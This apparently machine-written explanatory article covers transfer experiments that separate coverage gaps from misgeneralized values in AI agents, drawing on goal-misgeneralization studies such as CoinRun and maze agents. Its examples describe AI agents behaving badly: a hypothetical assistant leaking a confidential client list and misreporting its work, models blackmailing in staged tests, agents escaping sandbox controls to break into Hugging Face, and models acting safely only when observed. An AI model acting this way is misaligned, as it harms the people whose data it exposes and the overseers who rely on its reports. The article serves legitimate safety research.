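# Transfer experiments that test whether unsafe AI agents lack training coverage or learned the wrong values

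## Why safe behaviour in chat can fail when a model acts with tools: two explanations

Transfer experiments in AI safety measure whether safe behaviour that a language model learned in one kind of setting carries over to another. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting what comes next in a text. Developers train them to decline harmful requests, and in conversation they often do. But companies now also let models use tools to send email, run code and move files. When using these tools, a model sometimes does things it would have refused to do if a user had asked in chat. The experiments try to find out whether this happens because safety training never covered such situations, or because training gave the model a value that matched the intended one in every training case but differs from it elsewhere.

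### How a model learns, and what tools add

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a series of stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when its predictions are wrong. The result is a base model, which continues a given text, such as a recipe or a thriller, in the same genre. Researchers use the term "pretraining prior" for the behaviour that this stage alone would produce.

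Post-training then makes the base model more useful. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which for an assistant are mostly transcripts of good conversations, and the model learns to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and receives positive feedback for desirable ones and negative feedback for undesirable ones. When the feedback comes from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In practice, the training data is narrow. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) points out that such training usually compares two texts that the model wrote in answer to one short prompt.

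In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers have a language model write thousands of articles, stories or reports, then train a model on them as if they were more pretraining text. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of facts planted in models this way, the method works by repeating a claim across many different contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues used the method at Anthropic, which makes Claude, to change how a model predicts an AI will behave. Their documents included stories in which an AI behaves well. The method can therefore change a model's predictions without training it on examples of the task researchers later use to test it.

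A tool call is output in a fixed format that names a function and supplies its inputs. For example, a call to an email function might supply an address, a message and an attachment. The model writes the call, and software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the function and feeds the result back. The model then writes its next step. A setting is agentic when a model pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and its actions have effects beyond the text it writes.

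Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe four differences between agents and plain chat models. An agent's input is a long stream of messages, files and metadata, in which the decisive fact may never be stated outright. Its output consists of actions, and a harmful sequence can be made up of steps that each look harmless. The consequences of its earlier actions come back as new input. The scaffold also alters the model's processing by prompting for plans and keeping a memory. They argue that good behaviour in short text exchanges therefore gives weak grounds for expecting good behaviour from an agent, though they call the evidence preliminary. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a gap between chat and tool use even in a set-up without memory or planning. They tested five open-weight models and found that, depending on the model, between 10 and 52 percent of the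 harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available.

### The two explanations

Suppose an employee chatting with an AI office assistant asks it to send the company's confidential client list to an outside firm, and it refuses. A week later, a manager tells the same assistant to clear a backlog of supplier email by evening. After forty messages, the assistant reaches one from a supplier who says it cannot settle a disputed invoice without the client list. The assistant sends the list and reports at the end of the day that the inbox is empty.

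The first explanation is that the assistant has a coverage gap. Its safety training contained too few cases like this one for it to learn safe behaviour here, so it falls back on habits from pretraining. It learned to refuse only from conversations in which a user typed a harmful request and the model typed a reply, and the supplier's thread doesn't follow that pattern. In ordinary business correspondence, a request for a document tends to be followed by a message with the document attached. Kutasov and colleagues favour this type of explanation for the Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in staged tests. Nearly all of those models' safety training was chat without tools, and the researchers hypothesize that a model reverts to its pretraining prior where safety training is sparse.

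The rival explanation is value misgeneralization. The model learned a general value from its safety training that agrees with the intended one in training, and it pursues that value competently where the two disagree. The developers wanted the assistant to keep confidential material inside the company, but suppose it learned to avoid anything the user would object to on seeing it. An unintended value that fits the training data as well as the intended one is called a proxy. In chat, the people who rated the answers saw everything, so both values led to the same refusals. The supplier's email is a conflict case, where the two values lead to different actions, because the manager will see an empty inbox and a short report but never the attachment. The assistant sends the list, perhaps with a well-judged covering note, and doesn't mention this in the report.

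*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes a goal to a model when the model's behaviour can be viewed as carrying out that goal well. The model need not represent the goal internally or desire it, and "value" can be read the same way here. The explanation also doesn't assume that anyone rewarded the wrong thing, because a model can misgeneralize even when all the feedback it received was correct. If the raters had approved of leaks, the fault would lie in the feedback, which is a separate problem that researchers call specification gaming when a model exploits it.

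### What depends on the answer

If the assistant has a coverage gap, its developers should give it more varied safety data, such as examples of the model handling confidential files properly in email tasks, shared drives and customer tickets. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that training agents takes more labour and computation than training chat models, that complex behaviour is hard to grade, and that a released model may be used in many scaffolds its developer does not control. Even so, each new kind of example should help somewhat.

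Under value misgeneralization, adding more training tasks may not help. Suppose the developers add ten thousand email tasks, and the user reads every outgoing message in all of them. The proxy and the intended value both recommend keeping the list private, so the assistant passes every task while still following the proxy, and the developers get a misleading safety score. They would need disambiguating data, meaning examples in which the proxy and the intended value recommend different actions and training rewards or shows the intended one. For the office assistant, these are cases where the user would never notice a leak but training penalizes it anyway.

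Someone has to find such cases, and the agent's behaviour in them has to be graded correctly. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study the problem in simulated mazes and propose an automatic search for situations in which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. Nobody needs to know the proxy in advance, but the method assumes a reliable reward for the intended goal in the unusual situations it finds. That is a strong assumption for an office assistant, and the researchers concede that real reward functions may fail in such situations.

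The two failures may also differ in how much harm they can cause. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an agent whose skills break down risks only accidents caused by incompetence.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models with reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. They broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI suspects that training had reinforced cheating and that multi-agent training led to unauthorized communication. It is building new training environments in response, but whether more environments will be enough depends on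 what the models learned from the old ones.

### Whether the two collapse into one

An obvious objection is that a model can only learn a wrong value where training failed to rule that value out. If the data had included enough leaks that the user could not see, and each had been penalized, the office assistant could not have done well in training while holding its proxy. Value misgeneralization therefore requires missing data, so it seems to be the same thing as a coverage gap.

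Much of this is correct, and research on wrongly learned goals supports it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute proxy goals to training that covers only some of the possible situations. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals for which the trained agent acted optimally in every state it visited during training. A wrong goal in this set can survive training because it is consistent with everything the agent did there. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a formal result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to misgeneralization.

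Training can leave a coverage gap even when it contains the information that could correct the agent. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world where apples earn a point, hitting a monster loses one, and shields earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters are nearly always present in that time, so collecting shields is sensible. When the researchers let episodes run to 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even when that meant collecting fewer apples. Apples had brought reward in training and shields never had, but the agent had met too few situations in which this difference affected its score. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

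Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the general reason. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour in a share α of the training situations. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α in expected return. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this one. The theorem shows only that this is possible. Which policy a given learner settles on depends on its inductive biases, meaning which solutions are easiest for it to learn. Still, a few disambiguating examples in a large training set may not be enough to rule out the proxy policy.

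The two explanations share a precondition but describe different conditions of the model, and the difference can show in what the model does outside its training. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle, collecting penalties that it could observe. They count only the second failure as goal misgeneralization, and exclude cases in which a model breaks down or acts at random.

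The two explanations are harder to tell apart in language models. A game-playing agent without a learned response gets stuck, but a language model can fall back on its pretraining, which includes many examples of competent wrongdoing. A skilful leak could therefore come from either a coverage gap or a learned proxy. If the office assistant has a coverage gap, its aim should be less consistent, and its conduct ought to shift with incidental features of the thread. It might send the list to a curt supplier, politely refuse a formal one, and send a third the wrong file. If it holds the proxy, whether it leaks should depend on whether the user will find out, regardless of tone or tool. Real models may well have a proxy in some settings and little or no relevant training in others.

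The two explanations also differ in which data would repair the failure. If the model has a coverage gap, any safe example close enough to the test can help, because it teaches a habit the model lacked. If the model learned a proxy, it needs examples where the best behaviour for the proxy can fall short of the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Adding more such situations never produces a training signal against optimal pursuit of the proxy. Langosco and colleagues saw this in video games, where training on a wide variety of computer-generated levels did not prevent agents from learning a wrong goal, but varying the one feature that separated it from the right goal largely did.

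Researchers look for these differences with three experimental designs. A held-out environment is a test setting whose tools, tasks or domain were absent from the training being studied, so a model cannot do well there merely by repeating what it practised. A transfer matrix is a table with a row for each training environment and a column for each test environment, and each cell shows how training in the row's environment changed behaviour in the column's environment. A data-response curve plots safety in a fixed test against the amount or variety of safety training data.

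## What each explanation predicts, and where the predictions coincide

A small model with made-up numbers illustrates which tests can distinguish a coverage gap from value misgeneralization. No experiment has measured these quantities.

Suppose the office assistant's safety training consisted of chats and ordinary email tasks, and a person read everything it wrote in them. Researchers then test it in new environments that each offer a harmful way to finish the task. Two properties of a test matter in the model. The first is its distance d from the nearest environment in the safety training, with d = 0 for an exact repeat. The second is whether it is a conflict case, which depends on the proxy. If the proxy is "behave well when a person will read the result", the conflict cases are the tests in which nobody will read the result.

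If the assistant has a coverage gap, let its rate of unsafe actions be

0.6 × (1 − exp(−d))

Here exp(−d) is the share of the trained habit that remains at distance d. At d = 0 the whole habit applies and the assistant is always safe. As d increases, the habit weakens and the rate of unsafe actions rises towards 60 percent, the rate at which the assistant would take the harmful option on its pretraining habits alone. This rate doesn't depend on whether anyone will read the result. If the assistant has learned the proxy instead, we assume it acts unsafely in 5 percent of runs without a conflict and 55 percent of runs with one, at any distance.

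As an example, two tests are near the training (d = 0.1) and two are far from it (d = 2). In "reviewed email", a supplier asks for the confidential client list, and the assistant drafts its reply in the email program it knows from training. The manager reads each draft before sending it. "Unread email" is the same, except that the manager has switched on automatic sending and never opens the sent folder. In "reviewed database work", the assistant has to copy sales records to a partner's server with a database tool that its safety training never included. The copy keeps failing unless the assistant turns off the filter that hides customers' names, and an engineer reads every command. "Unread database work" is the same job run overnight, with nobody checking the logs.

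| Test | Distance | Conflict case | Unsafe rate with a coverage gap | Unsafe rate with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed email | 0.1 | no | 6% | 5% |
| Unread database work | 2 | yes | 52% | 55% |
| Unread email | 0.1 | yes | 6% | 55% |
| Reviewed database work | 2 | no | 52% | 5% |

Reviewed email and unread database work can't distinguish the two explanations. More runs wouldn't help, because the gap between 52 and 55 percent comes from the choice of 0.6 as the ceiling, and a ceiling of 0.636 would close it. Unread email distinguishes them easily, since in twenty runs an assistant with a coverage gap would leak about once and an assistant with the proxy about eleven times. Reviewed database work distinguishes them just as well in the opposite direction, since an assistant with a coverage gap is about ten times as likely to leak there as one with the proxy.

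Researchers often use honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that offer a model a harmful way to reach its goal and record whether the model takes it. If the scenario combines unfamiliar tools with an apparent lack of supervision, both explanations, missing training coverage and wrong values, predict misconduct. A high rate of misconduct then shows that the model is unsafe but gives almost no evidence about why.

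### Measuring distance and conflict

In a real test, d has to be estimated. The four differences between chat models and agents that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe (inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing) are a starting point. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also distinguish two kinds of generalization that safety training needs, to new scaffolds and to new situations. Swapping the email program for a database tool changes the scaffold, while replacing the supplier with a journalist changes the situation, so a test can be close to training in one respect and far from it in the other. They consider goal misgeneralization too broad to count as a failure of only one kind of generalization.

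The proxy and the true goal can also conflict mildly or severely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a situation "C-distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable return on the true goal. A situation where such a policy leaks one outdated phone number would be C-distinguishing only for a small C, while one where it leaks the whole client list would qualify even for a large C. If the conflict is very mild, a test may not reveal that the agent learned the proxy.

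Distance and conflict are also hard to vary separately. A proxy survives training only if conflict cases are rare, so those cases are usually unfamiliar in at least one respect. For example, the assistant's training never included automatic sending. Someone who believes in the coverage gap could argue that this makes unread email a distant test, and that the model should have predicted 52 percent there. To address this, researchers can set the distances before they see any results and add a control, such as an equally unfamiliar change to the email program that doesn't affect who reads the messages. If leaks rise with automatic sending but not with an unfamiliar layout, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation.

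### Predictions for the three designs

Suppose one test in a transfer matrix is unread database work. If researchers add reviewed database tasks to the training, the distance to the nearest trained environment falls from d = 2 to d = 0.1. If the agent has a coverage gap, its unsafe rate then falls from 52 to 6 percent. If it learned the proxy, the rate stays at 55 percent, because a person read every result in the new tasks too. If researchers instead add unread email tasks and penalize every leak, the database tool stays about as unfamiliar as before, so an agent with a coverage gap stays near 52 percent. The proxy no longer fits the training data, and if training removes it, the rate drops from 55 to 5 percent.

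If the agent lacks training coverage, gains across the whole matrix should shrink as the environments become less alike. They should also be roughly symmetric, so if training on email helps with databases, training on databases should help about as much with email. If the agent learned a wrong value, the gains should be less symmetric. Training with conflict cases should help in every test that has the same kind of conflict, while training without them should help in none of those tests. Real matrices can be asymmetric for other reasons, such as one environment being harder than another, so asymmetry is evidence of a wrongly learned value only when it matches which training included the conflict cases.

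The explanations also predict different changes in the unsafe rate as training data is added. Suppose successive batches of varied training tasks reduce the distance to the nearest trained environment from d = 2 to 1, 0.5 and then 0.1. If the agent has a coverage gap, its unsafe rate falls from 52 percent to 38, 24 and then 6 percent. If it learned the proxy, the rate stays at 55 percent however many batches are added in which a person reads the results, then falls steeply once there is enough data that distinguishes the proxy from the intended value.

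Abdel Sadek and colleagues found such a threshold in their mazes. They rewarded a simulated mouse in one task for reaching a piece of cheese, which was in the top left corner in most training mazes, so going to the corner was a proxy for reaching the cheese. They varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001 to 10 percent. With standard training on randomly drawn mazes, the agents kept going to the corner until that share reached about 10 percent. The threshold was similar in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1 percent in a task where the mouse had to tell the cheese from a dish. Langosco and colleagues found that 2 percent was enough in a different game. So there is no general figure for how much disambiguating data a developer needs.

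The fall isn't always steep. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a corner region of a maze and gradually enlarged the region. The agent's behaviour in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but it still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A coverage gap can also produce a sudden fall if one batch happens to closely resemble the test. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two explanations by the shape of the curve alone and also need to know what was in the batch that preceded the drop.

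Thresholds of this kind suggest that adding safety data could make an agent less safe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training tasks are disambiguating, a share of 10 percent. If the developer adds 9,000 tasks in which a person reads everything, the share falls to 1 percent. If the share is what matters, as it seemed to be in the mazes, the agent could go back to learning the proxy. Under the coverage model, by contrast, extra safety data can never make the agent less safe on a test.

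When an agent is tested on tools held out of training, a coverage gap predicts that it will fail where the tools are unfamiliar, while a wrongly learned value predicts that it will fail where it has an incentive to act unsafely. An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how easily the two explanations can be confused. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten example dialogues about evaluating a sum with two unknown quantities. In each, the computer asked for the unknown values and then answered. They then tested Gopher on sums with zero to three unknowns. It handled one and three, but when there were none it asked pointless questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues interpreted this as a misgeneralized goal of querying the user at least once.

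This reading is plausible because a sum without unknowns is the only conflict case in the set. But that sum is also the least familiar case, two steps from the examples, while sums with one or three unknowns are one step away. A sum with four unknowns would have been just as far from the examples without creating a conflict, but the tests stopped at three. Researchers can separate unfamiliarity from conflict in agents too, by running the task with and without a reader for each unfamiliar tool and doing the same with a familiar tool.

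Even a failure that follows the incentive doesn't prove that a model has the wrong value. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of chat models by Wei and colleagues, which distinguished two ways safety training can fail. In "mismatched generalization", a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover, which is close to a coverage gap. In "competing objectives", a request strengthens the model's aim of being helpful until it outweighs the aim of being safe, for instance by claiming that the harmful text is for research. Such a model may have learned the intended values but give safety too little weight under pressure.

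| Design | Prediction of a coverage gap | Prediction of value misgeneralization | Result that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer matrix | Gains fade as training and test become less alike | Gains in conflict cases, and only from training that contains conflict cases | Training on unread database tasks improves unread database work |
| Data-response curve | Gradual improvement from any variety that brings training closer to the test | Little improvement until enough disambiguating data arrives, then a steep fall in unsafe actions | A steep fall after a batch that is close to the test and also disambiguating |
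| Held-out tools | Failures with unfamiliar tools, whether or not anyone will read the result | Failures when nobody will read the result, even with familiar tools | Failures with an unfamiliar tool when nobody will read the result |

### When more agentic data fixes the problem

Developers who find an unsafe agent often add agentic tasks to its safety training. If the agent then behaves better, that is weak evidence of a coverage gap, because new agentic tasks usually differ from chat in two ways at once. They involve new tools, and they include long stretches in which no user is watching but a grader later checks the logs. In the model, training on unread database tasks with a penalty for leaks reduces the unsafe rate from 52 to 6 percent if the assistant had a coverage gap, and from 55 to 5 percent if it had learned the proxy.

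A developer would learn more by adding the unfamiliar tools and the lack of supervision in separate training runs. Kutasov and colleagues came fairly close to testing the tools alone. They attached tool definitions to chat tasks in which the tools were never useful, left the users' requests unchanged, and saw honeypot scores improve somewhat faster during training. A gain from such a superficial change fits a coverage gap well. But they also made the system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) more varied, and some of these were meant to describe a scenario in which helping with the harmful request was acceptable. Training on those prompts may also have made the intended values less ambiguous.

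### Naming the proxy in advance

If the assistant leaks the client list in unread email but behaves perfectly in unread database work, that counts against the proxy "behave well when a person will read the result". A defender of the value explanation can still propose a more complicated proxy, such as "behave well when a person will read the result or when the data sit in a database". If there is no limit on how complicated values can be, every possible pattern of leaks fits some value, and no experiment could count against the explanation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their account of goal misgeneralization, which predicts that training can produce either the intended goal or the unintended one, but not which it will produce.

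The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues use shows what a fair test requires. For a record of behaviour τ, they compute the probability that an agent with some goal would have produced it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

The sum runs over all the goals R considered, and η(R) is the weight given to each goal before observing the behaviour. The method compares this sum, p_agent, with a similar sum over fixed policies that don't pursue any goal. If the agent scores poorly on the intended goal and p_agent is the larger sum, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, where the possible goals were the squares an agent could reach, the method classified an agent that kept walking to the goal's old location as goal-directed with a probability above 99.9 percent. For an agent that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was about 7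 percent.

The weights η(R) make it harder to rescue an explanation after the fact by inventing a goal that fits the results. They must sum to one across all goals, so a researcher who allows for thousands of elaborate goals can give each only a little weight. Nobody can do the full calculation for a language model, and Langosco and colleagues concede that useful weights are hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable. Researchers can still follow the principle by writing down the proxy before the test, along with its closest rivals and the cases where their predictions differ.

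Langosco and colleagues tested which proxy goal an agent had learned when it ran to the end of each level of a video game and ignored the coin it was supposed to collect. It might have learned to move right, or to move to the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent kept moving right. Several proxies can fit the same training, so showing that an agent doesn't pursue the intended goal doesn't show which proxy it pursues.

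Predicting which proxy an agent will learn is hard. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because they rely on simpler features or bring rewards more often, but it isn't obvious which features are simple for a neural network. When they trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), however, maze agents generalized more by shape than by colour.

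Their study also shows that a value explanation can make successful predictions. They trained 108 agents to seek one object, or first one and then another, and recorded which object each agent went for in 276 pairings. They used three quarters of an agent's choices to calculate a score for every object, then used the scores to predict the remaining quarter. They correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 percent of the pairings, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Brown and Young also built a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, so the prediction can be made before the test.

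The researchers controlled every relevant feature of these mazes, and nobody has a comparable list of features for an office assistant. The agents also tended to pursue objects that shared features with their training goals, so their preferences partly reflect similarity to training, which distance is supposed to measure. Consistent choices in unfamiliar settings therefore aren't, by themselves, evidence against a coverage gap.

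With language models, researchers can avoid having to guess the proxy by planting one themselves. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was in position A. Nothing in the data was false, but the models learned to choose the position. Because the experimenters knew the proxy, they could check for it by moving the correct answer. Further training on questions without the bias reversed the shift, but unevenly. So recovery may not look like the clean drop in the model, even with a known proxy and the right kind of data.

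### Mixed causes

A real agent can have both problems. Gaps in training allow a proxy to form, so a developer who finds one problem has some reason to expect the other. The results would depend on how the two causes combine. The assistant might act on the proxy in half its runs and on old habits in the other half, perhaps because of incidental wording. The causes might also operate independently, so that either can trigger a leak. Or the assistant might act on the proxy in situations similar to its training and on old habits in less similar ones.

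| Test | Each cause governs half the runs | Either cause can trigger a leak | Proxy near the training, old habits far from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed email | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Unread email | 30% | 58% | 55% |
| Reviewed database work | 28% | 54% | 52% |
| Unread database work | 53% | 78% | 52% |

Unread database work doesn't help distinguish the pure explanations, but it can help show whether two causes are combined. If leaks there are much more common than in either unread email or reviewed database work, two causes are probably both contributing. The 78 percent figure is one minus the product of the chances that each cause fails to produce a leak, or 1 − 0.48 × 0.45.

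When either cause can trigger a leak, a developer can also mistake a partial improvement for support for a single explanation. Adding reviewed database tasks lowers the leak rate in unread database work from 78 to 58 percent, while adding unread email tasks with penalties instead lowers it to 54 percent. Adding both kinds of data lowers it to about 10 percent.

A proxy can also be partial. In the apples-and-shields grid world of Shah and colleagues, the agent trained on short episodes ended up with a goal somewhere between preferring shields only while monsters were around and always preferring them. An office assistant could likewise be only a little careless when nobody is reading, which would make its leak rate in unread email well below 55 percent even without a coverage gap. To distinguish this from a mixture, researchers would need the results for reviewed database work, where a partial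 proxy would produce few leaks.

### Other causes that produce the same patterns

Lack of skill can look like a coverage gap, because skills also tend to fail in unfamiliar settings. For example, the assistant may expose customers' names because it can't work the database filter. Shah and colleagues therefore call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended goal in the test setting, meaning that it could do the task well after a change of prompt or a little fine-tuning. Researchers can check this by explicitly telling the assistant to copy the records with the names hidden. If it succeeds, it had the skill, but this doesn't show whether a coverage gap or a proxy kept it from using that skill.

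A flawed reward signal can look like a wrongly learned value. If the graders of unsupervised tasks checked only that the job was finished, they rewarded leaks on those tasks, and the assistant learned the behavior they rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss a case where the two are hard to separate. InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They speculate that its training included few harmful questions, so that "provide an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, and may have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings were inconsistent, and the question was not resolved. A shortage of harmful questions would also be consistent with a coverage gap, so a flawed reward signal, a wrongly learned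 value and a coverage gap could each explain this case.

Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that exploits a flawed reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on it. Researchers can therefore run the training grader on the record of the test to help distinguish the two. If the grader scores the leak highly, the grading is at least partly at fault.

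Safe behaviour may also be harder to learn than the task itself. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) attributes part of the failure to the complex relationship between a task and its safe execution, and warns that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. In a transfer experiment, this would look like a coverage gap that closes unusually slowly.

Finally, a model that detects when it is in training or under test may behave well only in those settings. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built small models that show how closely this can resemble a coverage gap. They fine-tuned a language model on transcripts of two invented characters who answer multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly when a question is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B, and Bob does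 the reverse. The same questions appear under both labels. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 percent, close to the original model's 65 percent. Accuracy on label B questions fell from 40 percent to zero because training had favoured Alice, who refuses them. In another version, tasks were labelled by year. After training on 2025 tasks, the model still underperformed on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. Someone who saw only the year results would probably conclude that the training data had a coverage gap and ask for more data.

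The coverage model doesn't predict the drop on label B, because in that model training elsewhere may not raise a test score but can't lower it. Ordinary forgetting can also lower a score, but it is an unlikely cause here because the questions are the same and the model still answers them under the other label. Barzdukas and colleagues stress that their construction is artificial and may not resemble natural failures. It still gives researchers a reason to measure behaviour outside the newly trained environments before and after they add data, since a lack of coverage alone would not easily explain a new decline there.

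## CoinRun: adding varied levels to correct a wrongly learned goal

The data-response design goes back to experiments with video games. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) described them on the forum LessWrong and linked to an early version of the paper, and Langosco and colleagues published the conference version in 2022. Because experimenters write the reward in a game and can move a single object, they can work out which wrong goal an agent has learned, then change the training so that pursuing this goal no longer earns reward.

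### The formal definition

Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization when test reward is low and the record of moves, τ, is more probable under p_agent, the sum over possible goals given earlier, than under a matching sum over "devices". A device is a fixed rule d that turns observations into moves without optimizing anything, and η(d) is its prior probability:

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

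The comparison has to hold on average over the agent's test runs. The researchers can also rank the possible goals by p(τ | R) η(R), which is proportional to the probability of each goal after the test.

The researchers checked the definition in a grid world using scripted runs, not trained agents. In the video games, they didn't compute the sums and instead inferred the goal from the agents' behavior.

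According to the study, an agent can competently pursue a wrong goal only if a proxy exists and the training levels are varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Agents trained without such variety tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail elsewhere.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin on the way.

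The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The two parts had also learned different proxies. In the test with the permeable wall, the actor kept running right, while the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

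The researchers then trained more agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. When only 2 percent of levels had a randomly placed coin, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level much less often, and larger shares reduced this further.

### Separating wrong goals from clumsiness and luck

An agent with the right goal can also miss the coin because it plays badly. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. If the agent died or got stuck before reaching either, they counted the run as a capability failure.

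However, they counted capability failures on training levels, so the count doesn't show how well the agents could play when the coin was somewhere unusual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their mazes by also measuring how well agents achieved the proxy in conflict cases. Agents trained on too few such cases scored highly on the proxy there, so they could still navigate the mazes.

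An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. To estimate how many, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would pick up a coin it could not see. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would, which suggests that the coin had some influence on them. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found almost no such influence, since their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

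In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained another agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of them, while a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5 percent. They think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. The invisible coin is a better control because it leaves the agent's skill unchanged, but both comparisons show that an agent can get the coin in about 60 percent of levels while hardly pursuing it. Safety scores for language-model agents have the same weakness unless researchers know how often an agent that ignored safety would behave safely by accident.

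### The cheese and the keys

In the Maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. In the test, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they enlarged the corner region in which the cheese could appear from size 1 to size 16, the mouse's tendency to go to the corner weakened only gradually and persisted until the region was quite large.

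Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the mouse trained with a region of 5 by 5 squares in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They collected 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork, and the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. They could predict the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after they controlled for the length of the path, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to have drawn the mouse towards it.

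They also found signals inside the network that track the cheese. By changing one of 32,768 internal values, they could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze. So this mouse had learned to pursue both the cheese and the corner, and the maze's layout influenced which one it chose. Someone who saw only that it often ignored cheese far from the old region might well have diagnosed a coverage gap.

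In the third game, Keys and Chests, the proxy goal of collecting keys helps with the intended goal of opening chests. The agent earns reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned this proxy partly because it picks up keys more often than it opens chests.

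The agent also occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. This mistake looks more like a coverage gap, because chests were plentiful in training and the agent probably seldom had many unused keys on display. A single change to the test may therefore have exposed both a wrongly learned goal and a coverage gap.

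### Why a small dose worked in CoinRun but not in the maze

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and a pool of nearly 100 million levels. When the coin was always at the end of the level, their agent also learned to run to the end. When they placed the coin at random within the last 20 percent of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

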